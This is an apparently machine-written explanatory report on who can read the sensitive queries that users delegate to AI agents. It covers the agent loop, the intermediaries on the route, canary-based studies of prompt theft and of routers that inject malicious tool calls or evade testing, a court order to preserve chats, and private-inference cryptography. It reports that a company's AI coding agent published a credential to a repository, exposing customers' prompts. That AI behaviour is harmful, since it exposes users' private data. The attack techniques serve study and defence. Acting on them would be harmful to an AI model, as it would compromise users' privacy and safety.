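# Untrusted AI agents and private inference: who can read the sensitive queries a user delegates

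## What a delegated agent sees and who could read it

A delegated agent is an AI system that plans and takes steps for a person or organisation, called the principal. It calls a language model, as well as search engines, databases, websites and other services. The agent needs facts about the principal to be useful, and some of those facts reach companies that the principal has never dealt with.

A sensitive query is a prompt, search or lookup that reveals something the principal wants to keep private. Usually the content reveals it, but sometimes the content is innocuous and the principal wants to hide that the lookup happened, as when an employee opens the company's page on reporting a manager for harassment.

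*Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes machine learning privacy research around 2015 as mostly trying to stop models from leaking their training data. With agents, the data at risk is the user's own live data, such as her mail, her calendar and the question she has just typed. Protections range from data-retention contracts to encryption that lets a server compute on text it cannot read. Each keeps a particular party from reading particular data, so it helps to know the parties before judging the protections.

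### How an agent run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows. The agent software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message. It then makes a model call, sending the prompt to a server where the model runs. The computation on the server is called inference. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, which is an action outside the model such as a web search, a database lookup or a message. If the model requests a tool call, the agent software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back for another model call. The run ends when the model outputs an answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

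Each new request to the model contains all of the previous one. If the first prompt has length p and each step adds k, then n model calls transmit np + kn(n − 1)/2 in total and send the user's opening message n times. Anyone positioned between the agent and the model can therefore get nearly the entire history by intercepting one late request.

OpenAI's server lets software refer to an earlier response instead of resending it. Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use this option, partly because the server would have to store the conversation, which it may not do under some customers' contracts. Avoiding this storage means sending more data over the network, because Codex must resend the earlier conversation with each request. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version that still carries the gist.

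Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts the conversation. The software adds relevant notes to later prompts, so a fact the user mentioned in March can turn up in a request in June.

### Why an agent holds more than a chatbot

A company that runs a plain chatbot can enforce privacy at a single checkpoint, by filtering the answer before the user sees it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) gives five reasons why an agent has no such checkpoint. The agent draws on many kinds of sources, including databases, files, outside services and its own memory. Sensitive data passes through intermediate steps long before there is an answer to filter. Memory carries data from one session into another, possibly to a different user. The agent acts with delegated authority, and its permissions are often broader than the task requires. Finally, redacting or withholding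 data makes the agent less useful, so there is constant pressure to let it see more.

An agent can leak information through the wording of its queries, the material it retrieves, what it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, the notes it saves, and its final answer. A user normally looks at only the final answer.

Chaudhuri gives the example of asking an agent to go through her email and file the receipts from a conference trip. To find the taxi receipts, the agent needs access to her whole mailbox, including everything unrelated to the trip. She wants the agent to practise data minimisation, which means using only the sensitive information that the task requires. It may use her Social Security number to file her taxes, but not to file her expenses. Nothing in the loop itself enforces this. The data is in the prompt, and whether the agent uses it only when needed depends on the model's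 judgement.

### The clinic example

The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A doctor at a clinic prescribes a woman lithium, which is mostly used to treat bipolar disorder. She already takes ibuprofen for her back. She asks an agent whether she can take both, tells it to find a nearby psychiatrist who accepts new patients, and asks how much sick leave her employer allows. Nobody at work knows about her diagnosis.

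Suppose the company behind the app (the agent operator) runs the agent on its own servers. It buys model access through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many model hosts. The model host runs the model on machines rented from a cloud operator. Many agents have fewer layers, but none of these layers is unusual.

1. Her message goes to the agent operator. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the ordinary encryption of web traffic, covers it on the way, so her internet provider sees which service she contacted, when, and roughly how much she sent. The operator reads all of it.
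2. The operator sends the message, plus instructions and any stored notes about her, to the router. The router ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model host, so the full text sits inside the router in the clear. The host decrypts the text again to compute on it, in the memory of a machine that the cloud operator controls.
3. The model's output is a tool call to a drug-interaction database, with the words "lithium" and "ibuprofen". The database's owner reads both names and sees the address of the agent operator's server, not hers. The result comes back, and the second model call carries it past the router and the host together with everything before it.
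4. Next comes a web search, perhaps "psychiatrist bipolar disorder new patients Leeds". She typed neither "bipolar" nor "Leeds". The model inferred the first from the drug, and the second came from her stored notes. The search company reads the finished query.
5. The agent opens a psychiatrist's page from the results. The website's owner sees a request for that page at that minute.
6. The agent signs in to her employer's staff portal with her credentials and opens the sick-leave policy. The policy is no secret. The portal's log now shows that her account opened it on the evening of her appointment.
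7. The fifth model call produces the answer. The operator's software saves a note that she takes lithium and is looking for a psychiatrist.

Her opening message has passed through the router and the host five times, and the database's reply has passed through them four times. On the tool side, the database's owner knows the drugs but not who she is, and the employer, who knows her identity, doesn't know the reason.

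When ChatGPT searches the web, it typically rewrites the user's prompt into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It may add the user's general location and draw on saved memories. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants there. OpenAI does not pass on her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection) or her account details. It is less clear how many firms receive such queries. Peec's *ChatGPT search result providers* counts at least eight besides OpenAI's own index, but Peec is a vendor and inferred part of its list from server traffic.

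### The adversaries

In security research, an adversary is any party whose access a protection must guard against, even if that party has done nothing wrong. Most of the parties below are businesses doing what their customers pay them to do.

The agent operator sees the most, since it runs the loop, holds the memory and often holds the principal's passwords. The model host sees every prompt, because ordinary inference on a server typically requires the provider to have the text in readable form (Sun and Guzzo 2026, *Private AI*). Whether the host keeps prompts, and for how long, varies by provider. According to *Your data*, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models,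 including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days of retention.

A cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the software layer that runs customers' virtual machines, and can read any unprotected data in those machines' memory. Sometimes the cloud operator is also the model host. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon, not Anthropic, is the data processor for Claude.

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a router has access to the user's prompts, the tool definitions and outputs, any credentials in the traffic, and the tool calls that the provider returns. It can also change them, and the agent cannot tell an altered reply from a genuine one. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, in which nine injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials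 in transit. That is a small share, but the figures cover only active misconduct. If a router quietly stores prompts, a tester cannot detect it before somebody uses them.

The agent's tools include search and database services, which read the queries they receive, and websites, such as the employer's portal, which see the pages the agent requests. A network observer, such as an internet provider or whoever runs the office Wi-Fi, sees encrypted traffic. The observer can still use a side channel, which is information that escapes through timing, size, traffic or behaviour rather than through the content.

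An outsider with no access to any of these systems may still get the data by prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or email that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. An agent may also pass the data to other agents. For example, if the clinic user's agent hands the search for a psychiatrist to a booking agent, whoever runs the booking agent can read what it receives.

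Unlike most other potential readers, the state mostly reads records that others have kept. AI companies keep prompt records in indexed files, and the law firm Loeb's commentary *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls it inevitable that someone will subpoena or sell them. A government may also compel a company to start collecting them.

The last potential reader is the agent's designer, meaning whoever trained the model and wrote its standing instructions. The designer could read a user's sensitive information without access to the servers during the run if the agent normally sends detailed queries to a search engine the designer owns. Cryptographer Matthew Green makes this adversary central to his argument in *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering.

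### Curious or malicious, and what against who

Two distinctions apply to the whole list, and the first is how an adversary behaves. Cryptographers call an adversary honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, if it follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages it handles. A malicious adversary may do anything computationally feasible, including breaking the procedure. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) describes these as the two main models in secure computation. A drug database owner who logs "lithium, ibuprofen" and sells the log is honest-but-curious. An owner who returns a false result, or hides instructions in the result so that the agent sends back the user's name, is malicious.

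A security proof against a curious adversary may offer no protection against a malicious one, and agents increase the harm a malicious adversary can do. An altered reply gives a chatbot user a wrong answer, but with an agent it may be a tool call, which the software then executes with the user's permissions.

The other distinction is between hiding what someone asked and hiding who asked it. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai chat service hides who asked by removing the user's IP address before a prompt reaches OpenAI, Anthropic or another model provider, but the provider still has to read the prompt. Similarly, OpenAI promises in *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* that queries from workplace accounts reach the Bing search engine without user, device or session identifiers.

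This works well for a query like "lithium ibuprofen", which thousands of people might send, but badly when the text itself identifies the sender. A prompt that includes the clinic user's employer, city and appointment date identifies her even without an IP address, and agent prompts tend to be full of such details because they make the agent useful. If only the content is encrypted, a service that can't read her question may still detect that she sent one to a psychiatric helpline at eleven at night.

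### Five layers of an agent, five places to attack

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) groups the threats by part of the agent. The paper is about confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as protecting data in use by running computations in hardware-based, attested isolation.

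In perception, the agent takes in user messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The threats are eavesdropping and planted instructions, so the psychiatrist's web page in the clinic example belongs here. In planning, the model works on the accumulated text to produce the next step. An attacker may redirect the goal, or an infrastructure operator may copy the model or its standing instructions. Memory covers the current context and long-term notes, and the main worry is that someone who controls the machine reads them. Action means tool calls, where an attacker may steal the agent's credentials or alter a result on its way back. Coordination is communication between agents, and the obvious risks are impersonation and eavesdropping. A subtler risk is that the user's original wishes exist only in ordinary language, which every agent in a chain can misread or change.

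Against these layers they set four classes of adversary, in increasing order of strength:

- A1, an external attacker who crafts malicious inputs and watches from outside.
- A2, a compromised co-tenant, meaning another customer's workload on the same cloud hardware.
- A3, a malicious infrastructure operator with control of the hypervisor and the physical machine's configuration.
- A4, a compromised agent inside a group of cooperating agents.

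Protected hardware is designed to defeat A3. It helps somewhat against A2, and against A4 it can at least show which code another agent is running. It does little against A1, because a hijacked agent leaks data through its own legitimate outputs while the hardware runs it normally.

Forough and colleagues compared seven existing systems with this model. Two directly protect tool calls from tampering, one directly protects memory, and none directly protects against side channels. Most of the research behind such systems began with single model calls, so they cover planning and perception better than the rest.

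None of the model's four classes covers a search company or an employer's portal that receives a query in the normal way and reads it. The survey does note that the hardware's protection ends once data leaves the isolated environment. But in the clinic example, steps 3 to 6 all happen after that point, and those are the steps that make the system an agent.

### The protections by name

Private inference is any technique meant to let a model process a prompt without its operator reading it. It comes in two kinds.

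Encrypted inference relies on cryptography alone, through either homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read and return an encrypted result. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing one another's inputs.

In confidential inference, the prompt travels encrypted to a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. The software decrypts the prompt only inside the TEE. Before sending anything, a client can verify an attestation, which is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running there. The statement contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact software image. Xie and colleagues stress that this proves the identity of the code but does not show whether the code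 is benign, so someone still has to have read the source. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* observes that users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others.

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a protocol that fetches a record from a database without revealing to the database's owner which record it was. With PIR, the agent could check whether lithium interacts with ibuprofen, and the owner would learn only that someone had made a query.

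Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them. The provider still reads them during processing, and ZDR involves no cryptography. Anthropic excludes third-party websites and tools from ZDR, makes exceptions for flagged content and legal holds, and requires express authorisation to use its older form of ZDR with its most capable models. OpenAI leaves data sent to third-party services under those services' own policies. Customers cannot see whether a provider keeps its promise, although Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, found ignored ZDR settings by planting traceable bait in prompts.

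### What each adversary can read without these protections

The table takes the clinic example with ordinary TLS and nothing more.

| Adversary | What it can read | Does it know who she is? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operator | Her message, stored notes, every tool call and result | Yes | Anything in the run |
| Router or reseller | The full text of all five model calls | Only if the text identifies her | Prompts, answers and tool calls |
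| Model host | The full text of all five model calls | Only if the text identifies her | Answers and tool calls |
| Cloud operator | Whatever sits unprotected in the memory of its machines | Only if the text identifies her | Software and data on those machines |
| Drug database or search service | The queries it receives: the two drugs, or the search for a psychiatrist | Usually not | The results it returns |
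| Psychiatrist's website | Which page the agent opened, and when | Usually not | The text of the page |
| Employer's portal | That her account opened the sick-leave policy, and when | Yes | The text of the policy |
| Network observer | No content, only destinations, sizes and timing | Yes, on her own connection | Delays or blocks traffic |
| Outsider who plants instructions | Nothing directly, only what the hijacked agent sends out | Depends on what the agent sends | The agent's next steps |
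| Another agent, if hers delegates | Its share of the task and any shared memory | Only if the text identifies her | Its reply and the shared memory |
| The state | Whatever the parties above have stored or must now collect | Usually, by joining records | What companies must keep or hand over |
| The agent's designer | Nothing directly, only what the agent's built-in behaviour sends to it | Depends on what the agent sends | How the agent handles every request |

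## Field tests and court records: what happened to prompts at working services

Many parties in the clinic example could read the woman's data, though none of them necessarily would. Outsiders can't inspect a company's servers to find out, but they can put bait in a prompt and wait for somebody to take it. Two research teams did this on a large scale in 2026. Most of the remaining evidence comes from companies' own disclosures and a lawsuit against OpenAI.

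### Two million prompts with bait in them

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November. Each prompt contained its own web links and login credentials, planted secrets that security researchers call canaries. The credentials included keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys worked but belonged to empty accounts in which Dragos logged all activity.

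Each canary key appears in exactly one prompt. If somebody tries a key, Dragos knows which prompt leaked and which model, router and privacy setting it had chosen for that prompt. With the same key in every prompt, Dragos would learn only that someone had read at least one of them.

A single hit still doesn't identify the company at fault, because a prompt may pass through several. If a key leaks from a prompt that went through router R to host H, either could be responsible. H is the likely source if keys sent to H through other routers also leak and keys sent through R to other hosts stay untouched.

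This comparison works only if the tester knows which companies are on the route. Dragos therefore built a tool similar to traceroute, which lists the machines along a network path. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests to trigger errors. Each router wraps the error it receives from the next company in its own message, so the nested messages reveal the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

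### Break-ins at model hosts

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three model hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest. In late October, Dragos sent one host a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short windows. The attacker took every request sent in those windows, tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access.

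Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. KBY Technologies cautions that nobody has confirmed this as the cause, but if it is right, the theft happened before the host would have applied any retention setting. ZDR limits what a host keeps after processing a prompt, so it can't stop someone from copying the prompt on the way in. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag.

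The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). This is a fairly safe inference, because an attacker who takes every baited request in a window probably isn't selecting only the bait.

Together AI, another model host, disclosed on 21 November that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts. The company had collected the samples for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The samples came mainly from four days in June and July and included five decoy credentials that security researchers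 had planted. The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Unlike the October theft, this one was possible only because the host had stored prompts.

Other incidents that autumn show that prompts can be exposed well beyond the company that collected them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI. Notion makes workplace software, and many users of its assistant have probably never heard of Fireworks. The aggregator 302.ai, which resells access to many models, left a database of more than 18 million files, including chat records, open on the internet, according to *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Phala and NEAR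 AI, which sell confidential inference, also reported incidents in November.

People also read users' prompts when there has been no breach. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from leaked internal documents that OpenAI has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information.

### Resellers who kept copies

Some of the leaks Dragos found did not require a break-in. On one marketplace for model access, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers undercut the rest, then logged and kept the requests they received. Judging by their connections, these sellers appeared to be individuals at home. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand.

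A customer could reach such a seller without choosing the marketplace. One of the keys that the person in France tried had gone to a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every prompt, so at least one of these intermediaries was altering requests as well as reading them.

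In the clinic example, the agent operator picked the router, and the woman didn't know about it. Here, the operator might not have known about the next company, and the operator's contract with the router wouldn't bind a stranger on home broadband.

### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos's other main finding was about a Chinese AI lab that Moore's post did not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The same program also opened links in prompts sent to US hosts that resell the lab's models, so those prompts, or at least their links, were reaching the lab.

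Reuters then reported that the lab was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). MiniMax had already published an explanation on 24 November, which the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached outsiders. MiniMax's admission was narrower than the admission of a data breach that The News International describes.

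The explanation is plausible for the link-opening, since scanning links for threats is normal for security software. It fits the rest of the evidence less well. After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, a program running on another cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for MiniMax's models. A malware scanner has no obvious reason to do that.

Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a stored copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax acknowledges storing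 links. Perhaps an employee looking into Dragos's complaint found the link in a log and shared it with colleagues. This is a guess, and MiniMax has not commented on the Feishu message or the attempted downloads.

Even by its own account, MiniMax kept parts of requests that were marked for no retention. Those parts can be sensitive because many private links open for anyone who has them, so a stored link to a hospital letter can reveal as much as the letter itself.

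Like the Chinese companies, a large US provider kept returning to a secret link, The Hacker News reports. It was still visiting the link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has good reason to open an address it is asked about, but visits two months later mean that it kept the address.

### How the companies responded

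OpenRouter connects customers to more than 80 model hosts. On 22 November it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosts and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one host's entry point for one model. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is now adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. It will require assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status.

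Neither number measures how many hosts leaked. OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution. By 1 December it had not named the three hosts it dropped, and they may not be the three where Dragos found attackers. The 125 removals do show that OpenRouter had applied the ZDR label with little checking, since it now wants to validate endpoints that it had already been offering to customers under that label.

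Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three of the models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed. That advice helps with passwords, which users can change, but not with information like the diagnosis of the woman in the clinic example.

Customers have limited control over which hosts receive their prompts. By default, OpenRouter allows hosts that may store data, but software that calls it can refuse those hosts or require ZDR endpoints for a request. The anoni.net report notes that opting out of training is weaker than either setting because it still allows hosts that store prompts without training on them. Dragos recommends choosing hosts by name and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

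In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026), the programmer Senko Rašić calls the ZDR flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and argues that there was no security breach, only hosts breaking their promises. The first point holds up well, but the second doesn't fit the three break-ins, because a host may keep its retention promise and still lose its customers' prompts to attackers.

### The 428 routers

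The Dragos study was mostly about who reads prompts. The measurement of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, published in April 2026 as *Your Agent Is Mine*, also tested whether routers alter what comes back. The team, led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* gives the results:

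| Behaviour | Routers |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used planted AWS keys | 17 (all free) |
| Took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet | 1 |

About 2% of the free routers inserted code and about 4% used the keys. One case among 28 paid routers is too few to say much about paid routers in general. Even if the 28 had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The sample was not random, and the team bought from places where a hospital or a bank would not normally buy model access.

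The numbers are also probably too low for these particular markets, because some routers did nothing malicious while they were likely to be under test. Some waited until they had handled 50 requests. Others waited for a session in which the agent ran tool calls without asking its user, so an altered command would run before anybody saw it.

The researchers also tested whether a badly secured router can expose its users even if its owner means no harm. They set up weakly protected decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Strangers made around 40,000 unauthorised attempts to access them and sent about 2.1 billion tokens through them. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 401 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. The sessions exposed 99 credentials. People who use an unprotected router they found on the internet are presumably less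 careful than most, so these figures can't be generalised to all users of coding agents.

The researchers tested some defences that users can install without the provider's help, including one that blocks any tool call not on a list of permitted commands and another that flags unusual responses. In the longer term, they want model providers to sign their responses cryptographically so that the agent could detect any change made in transit. This would address the code insertion by nine routers but not the use of keys by 17, because a router can still read a signed message.

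### What bait can and cannot measure

The use of a canary, such as a planted link or login, is strong evidence that a secret leaked, and comparing many hits can show where. It is weaker evidence of who read the secret and why. An automated scanner may open a link without a person seeing the prompt, although a typed login attempt is harder to explain innocently.

An untouched canary proves much less. Suppose an eavesdropper tries a fraction q of the secrets it sees, chosen at random, and a tester sends n canaries. The chance that the eavesdropper tries at least one canary is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, 200 canaries give an 87% chance of detection. If the eavesdropper copies everything but tries nothing, q is zero, and no number of canaries will reveal the copying.

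This limitation matters especially for sensitive queries. Using a stolen key or password to get into an account leaves a trace. But a data broker who wants to know who takes lithium doesn't need to log in anywhere, so reading the woman's prompt and selling her name would not trigger a canary. The two studies are therefore much better at detecting credential theft than the kind of reading she is worried about.

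The two studies also don't show how often real secrets are taken. Dragos chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each, so dividing the hits by two million would not give a leak rate for ordinary users. The 99 credentials in the decoy routers' traffic were real, but that count measures exposure rather than theft.

### Prompts under court order

A court can obtain prompts and order a company to keep prompts that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Until then, OpenAI had normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. The news publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be deleting the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

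The order covered free and paid ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a ZDR agreement. The promise not to keep prompts, which had failed against intruders, protected those customers from this court because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve. But that protection depended on the judge's choice. She had ordered OpenAI to start keeping chats it had promised to delete, and OpenAI could technically have logged ZDR traffic if she had ordered that too.

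OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, since nearly all of the sample was unrelated to the case, but Judge Stein rejected its objections on 5 January 2026.

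The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. Most of the conversations were therefore available because OpenAI had stored them in the normal course of business, not because of the order. Removing names and account details protects the people in the sample only if the text of their conversations doesn't identify them.

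## Proofs: what computing on encrypted prompts guarantees

OpenAI could hand over 20 million conversations because it had stored them in a form it could read. With encrypted inference, the server would hold only ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and no key to decrypt them, so a court or an intruder could get nothing more from it. This protection rests on a mathematical proof rather than a company's promise, but the proof covers less of an agent's work than one might expect.

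### The simulation definition

In cryptography, a simulator is a program that tries to forge a record of everything the server sees during a model call, without having the prompt. If nobody can tell its forgeries from real records, a real record can't contain anything useful about the prompt, because the simulator made its forgeries without it.

In symbols, let x be the prompt and View(x) everything the server sees while processing it. Let L(x) be the leakage, a list of facts that the designers accept the server will learn. The protocol is private if there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every prompt x and every efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1,

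|Pr[D(View(x)) = 1] − Pr[D(S(L(x))) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here ε is a number so small that it makes no practical difference, and longer keys make it smaller.

If the model host in the clinic example had a method for detecting lithium in the encrypted prompts, it could run the method on real and forged records. The method would do better on the real ones, so the host could use it to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. The guarantee holds whatever the host already knows about the woman. If the host knows from her email address that she works at a hospital, the encrypted call adds nothing to that beyond L(x).

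L(x) usually includes the length of the prompt, the number of calls and which model the client asked for. The host also sees when each call arrives and from which account or address. In many designs the client decrypts each output token before asking for the next one, so the host can count the tokens in the answer. In the clinic example, the host would see five calls of increasing length, and the increases would reveal roughly how much text each tool returned. A client can hide some of this by padding every prompt to a fixed size, but then the server also has to compute on the padding.

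### Splitting a number between two servers

Secret sharing is the easiest technique to check against the definition. It splits each number into random-looking pieces for different servers, and is a common building block of secure multi-party computation.

This example uses arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The client wants to multiply its private input, 7, by a model weight of 5. It picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and sends it to server A. It sends the difference, 7 − 3 = 4, to server B. Both servers know the weight.

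1. Server A computes 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 4.
2. Server B computes 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 9.
3. The client adds the two results. 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 2.

The direct calculation gives the same answer, since 7 × 5 = 35 also leaves 2.

Server A received only the number 3. If the input had been 8, the client could still have sent 3 to server A and 5 to server B. That 3 is equally compatible with every input from 0 to 10, so the simulator for server A only has to pick a random number from 0 to 10. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the number server A receives, so ε is zero, and no amount of computing power helps server A learn the input. But if the two servers combine their numbers, they get the input, 3 + 4 = 7. The guarantee therefore depends on the companies that operate the servers not colluding, and no proof can establish that they won't.

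Multiplying two private numbers is harder, and language models do it constantly. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then xy includes the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither server can compute alone. A standard solution is to prepare random numbers a and b and their product c in advance, and to share all three between the servers. The servers then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These differences give nothing away, because a and b are random and nobody uses them again. The servers can now compute shares of xy from

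xy = c + db + ea + de

With x = 7, y = 5, a = 2 and b = 9, c is 7, d is 5 and e is 7. The sum is 7 + 45 + 14 + 35 = 101, which again leaves a remainder of 2. Each round of such multiplications requires an exchange of messages.

### Computing on ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client creates a secret key, which it keeps, and evaluation keys, which the server needs for some operations.

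Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, the secret key s is 7, and each message is a digit from 0 to 9. To encrypt a digit m, the client picks a random number a and a small random error, called the noise, computes b = a × s + 100m + noise, and sends the pair (a, b).

- **Encrypting 3.** With a = 412 and noise 2, b is 2,884 + 300 + 2 = 3,186, which leaves 186. The ciphertext is (412, 186).
- **Decrypting.** The client computes 186 − 412 × 7 = −2,698, which is 302 modulo 1,000. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the noise and gives 3.
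- **Adding.** Encrypting 4 with a = 95 and noise 3 gives (95, 68). The server adds the two ciphertexts number by number and gets (507, 254). This decrypts to 705, so the digit is 7 and the noise is now 5.
- **Multiplying by a weight.** The server multiplies the first ciphertext by 3 and gets (236, 558). This decrypts to 906, so the digit is 9 and the noise is 6.

The server added and multiplied without using s. But the noise grew with each operation, and once it reaches 50, rounding can give the wrong digit.

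Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than adding them. The product contains a term in s², which the ordinary decryption rule doesn't cover. The server converts the product back into a normal pair through a form of key-switching, using an evaluation key that is in effect an encryption of s² under s. Noise also grows much faster in multiplication than in addition.

The usual scheme for machine learning is CKKS. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, explain that it packs a whole vector of numbers into each ciphertext and that a language model has to be built from the three operations it offers, which are adding, multiplying and rotating the positions in the vector. The client turns its text into tokens and the tokens into vectors before encrypting, so it needs a copy of that part of the model. Matrix multiplication fits the three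 operations fairly well, but the server has to replace softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, with a polynomial approximation.

Every CKKS ciphertext starts with a limited number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up. When they run out, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the server can carry it out under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key that the client supplied beforehand. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with levels available for more multiplications, without ever exposing the message. Running a language model requires a long chain of multiplications, and bootstrapping is often the slowest part. Lim and colleagues consider existing systems far from practical deployment.

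CKKS results are approximate, and their small errors contain traces of the encryption noise. An attacker who obtains the exact decrypted numbers can use these traces to recover the secret key, so an agent should never share the raw numbers with anyone.

### What a cheating server can do

The simple versions of these protocols are proven secure against honest-but-curious servers, which follow the procedure. In the sharing example, a server that doesn't follow it can corrupt the answer without learning the input. If server A returns 5 instead of 4, the client computes 5 + 9 = 14 and gets 3 instead of 2, with no sign that anything is wrong.

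Protocols with malicious security add a check. For example, the servers may also hold shares of each number multiplied by a secret random factor. To avoid detection, a server that alters its share of the number must also alter its share of the product to match, which it can do only by guessing the factor. Modulo 11, it would succeed one time in 11, so real protocols use much larger numbers.

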